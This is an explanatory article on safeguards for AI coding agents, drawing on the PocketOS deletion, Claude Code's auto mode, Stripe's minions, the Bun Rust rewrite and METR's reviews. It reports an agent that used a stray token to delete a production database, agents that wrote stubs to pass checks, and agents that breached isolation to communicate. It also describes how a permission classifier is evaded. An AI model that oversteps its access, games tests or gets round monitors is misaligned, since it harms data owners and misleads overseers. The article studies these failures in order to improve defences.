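Giving an agent its own credentials helps only if it cannot find others. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, the company Crane founded, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway,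 PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. However, the only rule it quoted in full forbids destructive commands in git, the version control program, and does not cover storage volumes.

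Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of the cars that people were coming to collect. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab later gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to that account, the company recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and the agent's call had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

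The two accounts also differ on tokens. Crane says every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

| Action | Instruction or permission in force | Enforced control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a token from an unrelated file | Written safety rules, with the file within reach | No production tokens on the agent's machine |
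| The agent deleted the production volume | A token with access to the whole account | A token limited to web domains, or deletion protection |
| The backups became unavailable to PocketOS | Backups tied to the volume they copied | A separate backup that PocketOS had tested |

Before the incident, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through its API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes a change that extends the 48-hour period to both. This change would have saved PocketOS's database, but it does not protect against an agent that connects to a database and deletes its records, because that does not delete the volume.

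### Why people approve dangerous commands

Many coding agents ask a person for permission before running a command. This resembles a second approval, but the person may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. The prompt usually shows the command's text, which may not reveal what the command will do. The PocketOS command, for example, identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so its text did not show whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

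Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to requests they should reject, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

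The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers may be more careful with their own production systems. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for the prompts. Still, the decline during a session fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them.

Users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which lets the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

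### How auto mode decides, and how often it errs

Auto mode replaces most prompts in Claude Code with an automatic decision. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026. An action can pass at any of three levels:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's narrow permission rules allow. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
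2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because people can review them through version control.
3. A classifier, a separate call to a model, judges everything else, including shell commands and connections to outside services. A quick first pass leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the case before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action, and removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorized. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

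Anthropic measured both kinds of error, harmless actions that the classifier blocks and dangerous ones that it allows.

| Test set | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

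The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to the incidents above, because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It represents about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the branch's history.

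Later tests gave somewhat better results. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. That leaves 110 commands, about one in ten, that got past both. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

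Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% result, because reviewing one planned production change differs from answering the fiftieth permission prompt of the day. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern design rather than safety, but they suggest that people use judgment when the question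 is worth their time.

Auto mode might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since its default rules block searches for usable credentials. But if the agent had already held the token, the classifier would have had to assess the deletion without access to the tool results that might have shown what was on the volume. A token limited to web domains would have made the call fail even if the classifier had allowed it.

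## How Stripe runs unattended agents on isolated machines

The payments company Stripe lets some of its coding agents run commands without asking for permission. These agents, called minions, work unattended on machines that have no access to production. A person takes over when a minion finishes or uses up its attempts.

Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account by the engineer Alistair Gray from February 2026, reports over 1,300 merged pull requests a week, up from about 1,000 ten days earlier. Stripe's agents, called minions, wrote all the code in them, and people reviewed it. Stripe's software handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year. Much of it uses libraries that exist only at Stripe, so little about them appears in models' training data.

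### One request in Slack

*How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) describes a small task that the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski gave to a minion. Kaliski asked in Slack for a better code example on a web page about payments between machines, and added an emoji reaction that selected the repository. Within seconds, Stripe's system created a branch and started a development machine. The minion's prompt was "Implement this task completely", followed by the Slack message.

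A prompt this short works only if the harness supplies the missing context. An engineer who starts a minion from a Slack thread gives it the whole thread, including any links. Before the agent starts, ordinary code fetches the linked pages that look useful, such as tickets and internal documents, so the agent does not have to decide to look them up.

This is a much less detailed statement of intent than the three files in Anthropic's playbook. A thread may contain the reasons for a change, but it may also contain abandoned ideas, and nobody has to write down what counts as done. That matters less for small jobs. According to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly*, minions do best on well-defined tasks such as configuration changes, dependency upgrades and minor refactoring.

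Engineers can follow a minion's decisions and actions on a web page while it works. When it finishes, it prepares a pull request from Stripe's template, and the engineer who asked for the work looks at the code. If the code is good, that engineer opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it. Otherwise, the engineer can send the minion more instructions or finish the job by hand.

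### A prepared machine with no route to production

Each minion works on a devbox, the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use. The devbox holds the company's source code and runs the services under development. Setting one up involves copying very large repositories and filling the caches that make builds fast. Stripe does this in advance for a pool of machines, so a new devbox is ready within 10 seconds with a recent copy of the main branch.

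An engineer may have half a dozen devboxes running at once, often one per task, and agents on separate machines cannot overwrite each other's files. The machines are standardized and easy to replace, so the engineer can discard one that an agent damages. The short wait for a clean machine probably helps safety too, because if it took half an hour, engineers would be tempted to run agents on their laptops, where the agents could access their passwords and tokens.

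Devboxes are part of Stripe's QA (testing) environment and give minions no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary network addresses. A minion that found a production token in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did, would still need a network route to the production service, which a devbox should not have. Stripe therefore skips permission prompts, which people tend to approve without reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents "meant to be isolated from one another" found a way to communicate, so a team should test its isolation before relying on it.

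Some of a minion's actions take effect outside the devbox by design. Its tools connect to internal systems and outside services, and Stripe has a separate security framework to stop minions from using these tools destructively. CI also runs code the minion wrote, so the CI machines need limits of their own. Once a faulty change is merged and deployed, it runs in production with whatever access the surrounding code has, and the devbox offers no protection.

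### Fixed steps around the agent

In an ordinary agent loop, the model decides whether to run the checks and when to stop. Stripe moves some of those decisions into blueprints, which are workflows written in code.

A blueprint works much like a state machine, a program that is always in one of several named states and moves between them by set rules. In some states, the blueprint starts an agent, which chooses its own tool calls until it finishes that part of the job. In others, it runs ordinary code without a model. In the minion blueprint, agents handle "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", while ordinary code handles "Run configured linters" and "Push changes". A linter checks code for style and common mistakes without running it, and pushing sends the branch to the shared repository.

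A simplified version, based on Stripe's description, looks like this, with the agent steps in capitals:

```
take a prepared devbox
fetch the pages linked in the request

IMPLEMENT THE TASK
run linters and fix what they report
push the branch
run CI                             # round 1

if CI fails:
    apply any automatic fixes
    if failures remain:
        FIX THE FAILING TESTS      # the only repair attempt
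    run linters and fix what they report
    push the branch
    run CI                         # round 2

return the branch and CI results to a person
```

Suppose Kaliski's new code example breaks a test elsewhere on the site. The first CI round reports the failure. Many of Stripe's tests come with an automatic fix, which the blueprint applies without a model. If this test has no automatic fix, the agent receives the failure and edits the code on the devbox. The blueprint then pushes the branch again. If the second round also fails, the branch goes back to Kaliski.

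The agent cannot skip the linters by saying it has finished, because its closing message only moves the blueprint to the next state. It also cannot give itself another repair attempt. These controls enforce the order of work, but a linter that runs every time will still miss mistakes it has no rule for.

Stripe says that fixed steps save tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for, and give the agent fewer chances to go wrong, but it has published no measurements of either effect. Some teams have written their own blueprints for migrations, which make similar changes across the whole codebase, when the cases vary too much for an ordinary script.

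### Rules and tools for the task at hand

Stripe's codebase runs to hundreds of millions of lines. If every session began with the rules for all of it, they would fill the model's context before the agent had read any code. Stripe therefore attaches almost every rule to a directory or file pattern, and the harness adds the rule to the context when the agent reaches matching files. In Kaliski's task, the agent might receive the rules for public web pages but not those for bank transfers.

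Minions read the same rule files as Cursor, and Stripe converts those files for Claude Code. An engineer who corrects a rule therefore corrects it for all three agents. However, an agent receives a directory's rules only if it goes to that directory. If a change to a web page breaks an assumption recorded in the payments directory, and the agent never goes there, a test or a reviewer has to catch the mistake.

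The set of tools given to an agent needs similar limits. Stripe's agents share an internal server called Toolshed, which in February 2026 offered nearly 500 tools for jobs such as searching code, reading tickets and checking builds. Toolshed uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other systems. The model needs a description of each tool it may call. If each description took a hypothetical 200 tokens, 500 tools would take up 100,000 tokens before the task began. The model would also have to choose among many similar tools at every step.

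Minions receive a small set of tools by default, and engineers can add groups of related tools for their own minions. Keeping the set small reduces the harm an agent can do outside its devbox, as long as the tools in it are safe.

### Why a minion gets only one repair attempt

Stripe runs its quickest checks first. Selected linters run on the devbox with each push and take less than five seconds. CI then runs only the tests that appear relevant to the change, from a suite of more than three million.

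Stripe explained in April 2026 how this selection works for its Ruby code. CI records which files each test opens. When someone changes a file, CI runs the tests that opened it before, any tests that failed previously, and a small group that always runs. At least half of builds run less than 0.5% of the Ruby tests, or fewer than 500 of about 100,000 test files. So when a minion's change passes CI, it has usually passed a few hundred test files. Stripe gave a total of 1.2 million Ruby tests in April and has not explained how that number relates to the three million.

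Even with this selection, every CI round uses time, computing power and tokens. Stripe allows at most two rounds and expects diminishing returns from more. This can happen even if the agent remains just as capable in later rounds, because it usually fixes the easy failures early and is left with the hard ones.

Suppose that 100 branches fail their first CI round. The probabilities here are invented. On 50 branches, the agent has a 60% chance of fixing the fault at each attempt. On another 30, it has misunderstood the problem and has a 10% chance. On the last 20, the failure is unrelated to the agent's change, and it has no chance of fixing it. Each attempt requires one CI run.

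| Repair attempt | Branches still failing | Expected repairs | CI runs per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 52 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 | 11.0 |

By the fourth attempt, each repair takes more than three times as many CI runs as on the first, although the agent's chance of repairing any particular branch stays the same across attempts. If every branch had the same chance of repair, the number of runs per repair would stay constant, and the argument for stopping early would be weaker.

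Failures unrelated to the change are common. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that more than half of the projects it examined had at least one flaky build, whose result can change when someone reruns the same code. An agent that tries to fix such a failure may alter correct code. When Stripe's CI detects a flaky test, it creates a separate ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test.

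In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) gave three inexpensive models up to ten repair attempts in several systems that write, test or translate code, and measured the gain from each attempt. The first attempt brought the largest gain in every system. Most of the total gain came within three or four attempts, and after five to seven, further attempts added almost nothing.

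But the systems differed greatly. In code translation, the first repair raised the completion rate by an average of 32% and the second by only 1.5%. In a basic chat loop that wrote tests, the first repair raised it by 267% and the second by another 92%. A limit of one repair would have made little difference to the translation system but stopped the chat loop much too early.

The same study offers some support for Stripe's preference for early feedback. One code-writing system succeeded far more often on its first attempt when the prompt included the tests. Without them, it caught up mostly at the first repair, when it received the test results. Giving an agent useful information at the start can therefore save a repair round.

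More reasoning does not necessarily get a model past a failure either. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models that guided their own repairs solved most of the recoverable problems in two passes. After that, they kept making similar edits in the same places, and higher reasoning settings did not improve the results. The models included GPT-5.3 Codex, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may need fewer attempts or make better use of extra ones.

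These studies support a low limit, but they cannot show that one repair is the best limit for Stripe. The company could test this by allowing a second repair on a random sample of failing branches and counting how many then pass. The limit applies only to unattended work, and an engineer can still send a minion back with new instructions. The engineer may know something the agent could not find out, for example that the failing test is out of date.

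Passing a failing branch to a person also seems wiser than letting agents build on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the previous one left. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point, only 27% passed again at a later request.

### What the weekly count leaves out

The count of 1,300 dates from February 2026, and Stripe does not appear to have published a newer exact figure. The organizers' summary of Gray's talk *Stripe Minions* (2026), recorded in May, mentions "thousands of agent-written PRs a week", which suggests growth but is imprecise and may include PRs from other agents. There is also a claim online that AI writes 40% of Stripe's daily code, but Port, a software vendor, could not trace it to Stripe in its survey of public sources, *Inside Stripe's software factory*.

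The number of merged pull requests also doesn't show how often runs succeed, because Stripe does not publish the total number of runs. As a hypothetical example, about four in five runs would lead to a merge if minions made 1,600 attempts a week, but only one in four would if they made 5,200. The count also omits some useful work, since it includes only pull requests with no human-written code and so excludes runs that an engineer completed by hand.

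*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) groups agents' rejected bug fixes under 14 reasons and attributes 21 of the rejections, or 6.9%, to builds that kept failing. A similar breakdown from Stripe would help show whether its minions fail mostly because of unclear requests, missing context or the limit on repairs.

Stripe also gives no rate of defects or reverts for minions' changes, so outsiders cannot compare them with changes that engineers wrote. According to Vo, the company can recover from a bad release because it uses blue-green deployment, which keeps the old version of a service available beside the new one so that engineers can switch users back. Stripe has not published how often a minion's change has made that necessary.

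Reviewer time may be the most important missing figure. Assuming 15 minutes per review, 1,300 reviews a week would take 325 hours, or the full working time of about eight people. This excludes the time engineers spend checking the work they requested before it goes to review. In StaffEng's *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*, Will Maier, who leads growth engineering at Stripe, says some engineers may feel deluged by "sloppy PRs filling up the review queue" and by bugs they have to clean up. Maier was discussing AI tools at Stripe in general, so his remark does not show how good minions' work is.

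Vo says product managers, designers and customer-facing staff can also start minions from Slack. If they can't judge the resulting code, the reviewer is the first person to check it properly.

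## The Bun rewrite and what a test suite can prove

People at Stripe review every minion's pull request before merging it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a pull request too long to review this way. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines to Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read it.

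Coding agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner supervised the agents alone and relied mainly on Bun's existing tests to check whether the new program behaved like the old one. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so the account also promotes an Anthropic product, but it describes the project's mistakes in detail.

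Sumner wanted to leave Zig because it makes programmers release memory by hand. Bun's developers kept finding places where the program used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code with many of these errors.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner chose to translate everything at once and change Bun's behavior as little as possible. The work had six steps:

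1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each kind of stored data had to remain valid.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files. None of the resulting code worked yet.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents got Bun's basic commands to run.
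6. Agents repaired the code until every test passed, first on their own machine and then in CI.

In most steps, one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. Sumner checked their output for problems. When a mistake recurred, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The first serious problem came two minutes into the full translation, when agents sharing one copy of the repository ran git commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. Stripe avoids this by giving agents separate machines, but Bun's repository was too big for Sumner to fit a copy for every agent on one disk. He split the agents among four copies and had Claude add an instruction banning the commands.

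That advisory control was enough for git, but some of Bun's tests start thousands of programs or write gigabytes to disk. Sumner needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" for these, so he had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or roughly 20 cents per line of Rust. That excludes Sumner's time and the machines that ran the tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Long rewrites can also overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the old program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can grow past two years this way. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so the old program had little time to change.

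### Reviewers that saw only the code

Sumner had separate agents write and review the code because an agent tends to favor accepting code it has just written. In Sumner's examples, the reviewing agent received only the changed lines, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

One reviewer caught a bug in code that closes a connection to another program on Windows. The code passed the connection to a library that finishes closing it a moment later, but Rust freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory. The code had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

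The reviewers were also Claude, so they may have shared some of the writer's blind spots. Sumner read much of the Rust beside the original Zig and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. Reading a sample of the code helps to judge the process, but it can't show that the lines nobody read are correct.

### What 60,000 tests missed

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check what Bun does when it runs a program, so the same tests worked for both versions. The Linux suite has 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. After the first CI run, 972 test files were failing, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the change once the full suite passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

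By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, both languages let programmers assert that a condition holds. The code inside Bun's Zig assertion always ran, but the compiler removes the kind of Rust assertion the agents used from the version that users receive. One of these assertions contained a step that the development server needed to update a web page after an edit, so updates sometimes failed for users even though they worked in the version for developers.

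Another regression came from an unfinished translation. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version made room for 2,048 names in each extra block. An agent wrote 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it and crashed. A simple search for comments that mention placeholders or later phases would have found this before the merge.

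The passing suite proved that the Rust version gave the expected result in every case the tests covered, but it could not prove that both versions behaved alike on a project with 300,000 file names if no test included such a project.

Sumner kept the merge separate from the release. Claude Code began using the Rust version on June 17, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy. Prisma, which runs customers' apps on Bun, also adopted a preview after testing it for the memory leaks and connection failures Prisma had seen in the old version. Bun (2026) published the first stable Rust release on August 20. The count of 19 predates that release, so it may understate the total.

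The new version also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. The old test suite alone could not have shown that improvement, because the Zig version had passed it too.

### The old program as an answer key

Testing software requires a source of expected answers. In a port, which moves a program to another language or system while keeping its behavior, the old program supplies them. An engineer who wants to know what the new version should do with an odd input can run the old version. An agent can do the same thousands of times without asking anyone. The number of remaining differences between the two versions' outputs also shows how much work is left.

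Willison (2026) quotes an account of a stricter comparison at Ladybird, a web browser project. A developer used Claude Code and Codex to port part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. This comparison can reveal a difference that nobody has written a test for, if someone supplies an input that triggers it.

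Chacon's *Grit* describes agents porting Git to Rust until the port passed Git's whole test suite. Git, like Bun, already had a large collection of expected outputs. A company whose old program has few tests can still compare the new program's outputs with the old one's, but it first has to collect realistic inputs.

The old program's output can be wrong. Bun's agents copied an error from the Zig code that could cause a write just past the end of a block, and the smaller block size made the error reachable in practice. The copied error would pass a comparison with the old program until someone decided that the old behavior was a bug.

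### GitHub's rewrite in 128 steps

GitHub ported the program that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust in 2026. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes it as a rewrite that GitHub could not have had the resources for before agents. Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced the old program piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that a bridge between the two languages let old and new parts run together, so the team kept releasing the product throughout.

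| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Merging | One pull request | 128 pull requests |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Checks before merging | Existing test suite, AI reviewers, one engineer's partial reading | Automated tests and human review |

GitHub used automated tests and human review to check that the new parts matched the old ones. Replacing the parts gradually gave it a further check. If one converted part fails in a release, engineers have a smaller change to search and may be able to restore the old version of just that part. Bun's team had to look for each regression in a program whose code was all new.

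Even in smaller steps, there was too much code to read closely. The 800,000 lines were split over 128 pull requests, an average of 6,250 lines each. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that nobody read all the Rust. He adds that Stephen Toub led the work while teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other software, although GitHub advertised it as done by "just one engineer and a team of agents."

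### A new feature has no answer key

Suppose the county library asks an agent for a new feature. Borrowers should be able to reserve a book that is out on loan and receive an email when it is ready. The agent writes the feature and three tests:

- When someone returns a reserved book, the first borrower in the queue gets an email.
- The second borrower gets no email until the first has collected the book.
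- A borrower who cancels gets no email.

All three pass. On Tuesday somebody returns a reserved novel to the county's northern library. The first borrower in the queue, who lives in the south, gets the email and drives to the southern library. The novel is still in the north, because the van between the libraries doesn't come until Thursday.

The tests and the code both treat "returned" and "ready" as the same thing. More tests from the same agent would probably repeat the misunderstanding, but somebody who works at the desk could have corrected it in one sentence.

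If the library had been porting an old reservation system, the old system would have waited for staff at the southern library to scan the book. Running both programs on one week of returns would have shown the new one sending the email two days early. The code is about as hard to write in either case, but only the port has an old program whose behavior records the missing requirement. Success with a port of 535,000 lines is therefore weak evidence that an agent can write a small new feature unsupervised.

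### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how often code that passes automated tests is good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which an agent proposes a patch and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 agent-written patches as they would ordinary pull requests. The patches covered 95 problems in three projects, and all but 31 had passed the grader.

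The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure to get an adjusted score. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the share of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction averaged 24 percentage points below the share that passed the grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

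Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch did not correctly solve the problem.

The last two reasons are more worrying because they mean the tests passed even though the software did not work. Style problems may matter less to users, but they affect whoever has to change the code next.

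The comparison put agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. However, METR favored the agents by telling maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests. The maintainers also had no CI results to consult. METR concludes that benchmark scores can overstate usefulness, but does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code.

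The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These 2024 and 2025 models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the figure of one half should not be applied to current agents. The reasons for rejection were already shifting. Claude Opus 4 produced many more patches that failed only on code quality than its predecessor did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. METR found weak signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best model at each date.

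A fair update would give maintainers patches from current models and let the agents answer comments. It would also need different problems, because OpenAI has stopped using this benchmark, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Bun's experience with a much stronger model is encouraging, but that work was a port, so it doesn't establish how many new patches a maintainer would accept.

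### Agents that satisfy the check instead of the task

Some code passes its tests but is still wrong because the tests are incomplete. In other cases, the agent finds a way to satisfy the check without doing the work, which researchers call test gaming or reward hacking. When Sumner asked agents to make Bun's code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, empty versions that compile but do nothing. Agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds.

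Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behavior stopped within hours. Bun's test suite was a second defense, because an empty function fails any test that depends on its result. The episode shows that a strong model can write stubs, but Sumner does not report how many the agents wrote.

METR's review measures more broadly how often patches pass tests without doing the task, whatever the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing patches that maintainers found did not solve the problem. This happened even though SWE-bench hides the grading tests from agents, so few of these patches can have been written to fit a particular test.

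Anthropic's block on editing test files does not prevent an agent from writing code that handles only the cases in the visible tests. Hidden tests do help with this narrower problem, because a second set with other cases, which the agent can't access, would expose such code. But the team gives up some useful feedback by hiding tests, and if it shows the agent each hidden result, the agent can gradually fit those tests too.

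Hidden tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one change may be too strict for other correct solutions. For example, a test might require an exact error message that the request never mentioned. METR checked a small sample for this problem and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 problems.

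Property-based tests replace examples with a rule that must hold for every input, and software generates the inputs. For the library, the rule could be that no overdue email goes out before the due date has ended at the borrower's own library. The hand-written tests missed the fault with the nine o'clock emails, but generated dates, times and locations could have caught it. The agent can read the rule without learning which cases will come up. But a program that never sends email also obeys this rule, so the team needs a second rule that every overdue book leads to an email.

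Bun's team also uses a related method called fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes and similar faults. After the merge, they began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes.

Comparison with a reference program makes gaming even harder, because the reference program can supply the expected output for every new input. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, with a stated tolerance for small differences in decimal results. The plugin then generates unusual cases and adds defects to the new code to see whether the tests catch them. The plugin's best verdict is "PROVEN", which is too strong for any comparison on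 a limited set of inputs.

The planted defects show whether the tests catch mistakes. If someone changes a limit from 2,048 to 64 and every test still passes, the suite does not check that limit. Bun's team learned of this gap from its users, but a planted defect could have revealed it before the merge.

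## How OpenAI built a product without hand-written code

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began a new app in an empty repository and decided that nobody would write any of the code by hand. Unlike the agents that rewrote Bun, the team's agents had no earlier program to compare their work with. According to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), Codex wrote everything in the repository over the next five months, including the tests, the CI configuration and the documentation. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers have used the app.

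The team deliberately banned hand-written code. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers could not finish it themselves, so they had to work out which tool or piece of information was missing and have Codex add it. Ryan Lopopolo, who led the experiment, says in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half this was ten times slower than doing the work himself. He estimates that the whole product still took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same app by hand, so neither estimate has been tested.

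By February 2026, the repository held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. At that rate, merging 1,500 pull requests in five months, or about 108 working days, would take an average of about four engineers. The team grew from three engineers to seven, so the rate is plausible if most of the newcomers joined late. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the rate was about 3.5 at the end of December and between five and ten in January, after the team moved to GPT-5.2.

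### From one large instruction file to a map

At first the team put all its guidance into one big AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex reads at the start of a session. The file took up context that Codex needed for the task and the code, so Codex missed some constraints. When every rule was marked as important, Codex tended to ignore the guidance and copy whatever code was nearby. Engineers stopped maintaining the file, so old rules stayed in it beside current ones. A single long file was also hard to check automatically for outdated or missing guidance.

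The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and made it a map to a folder of documents in the same repository.

| Part of the folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| Design documents | Past decisions, their verification status and the team's working principles |
| Execution plans | Active and completed plans for large jobs, and a list of known shortcuts to fix |
| Product specifications | What each feature should do |
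| Generated files | Descriptions that software produces from the code, such as the database's structure |
| References | Guides to outside tools, written for language models |
| Quality scores | A grade for each part of the product |

An agent changing the settings page can use the map to find the relevant specification without reading the rest. For a large job, the agent keeps a plan in the repository and records its progress and decisions there, so a later session can continue the work. In a London talk, *Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), Lopopolo warned that a person who approves a plan without reading it may be giving the agent instructions that nobody wants. He recommends submitting the plan as its own pull request and having a person read every line before the work starts.

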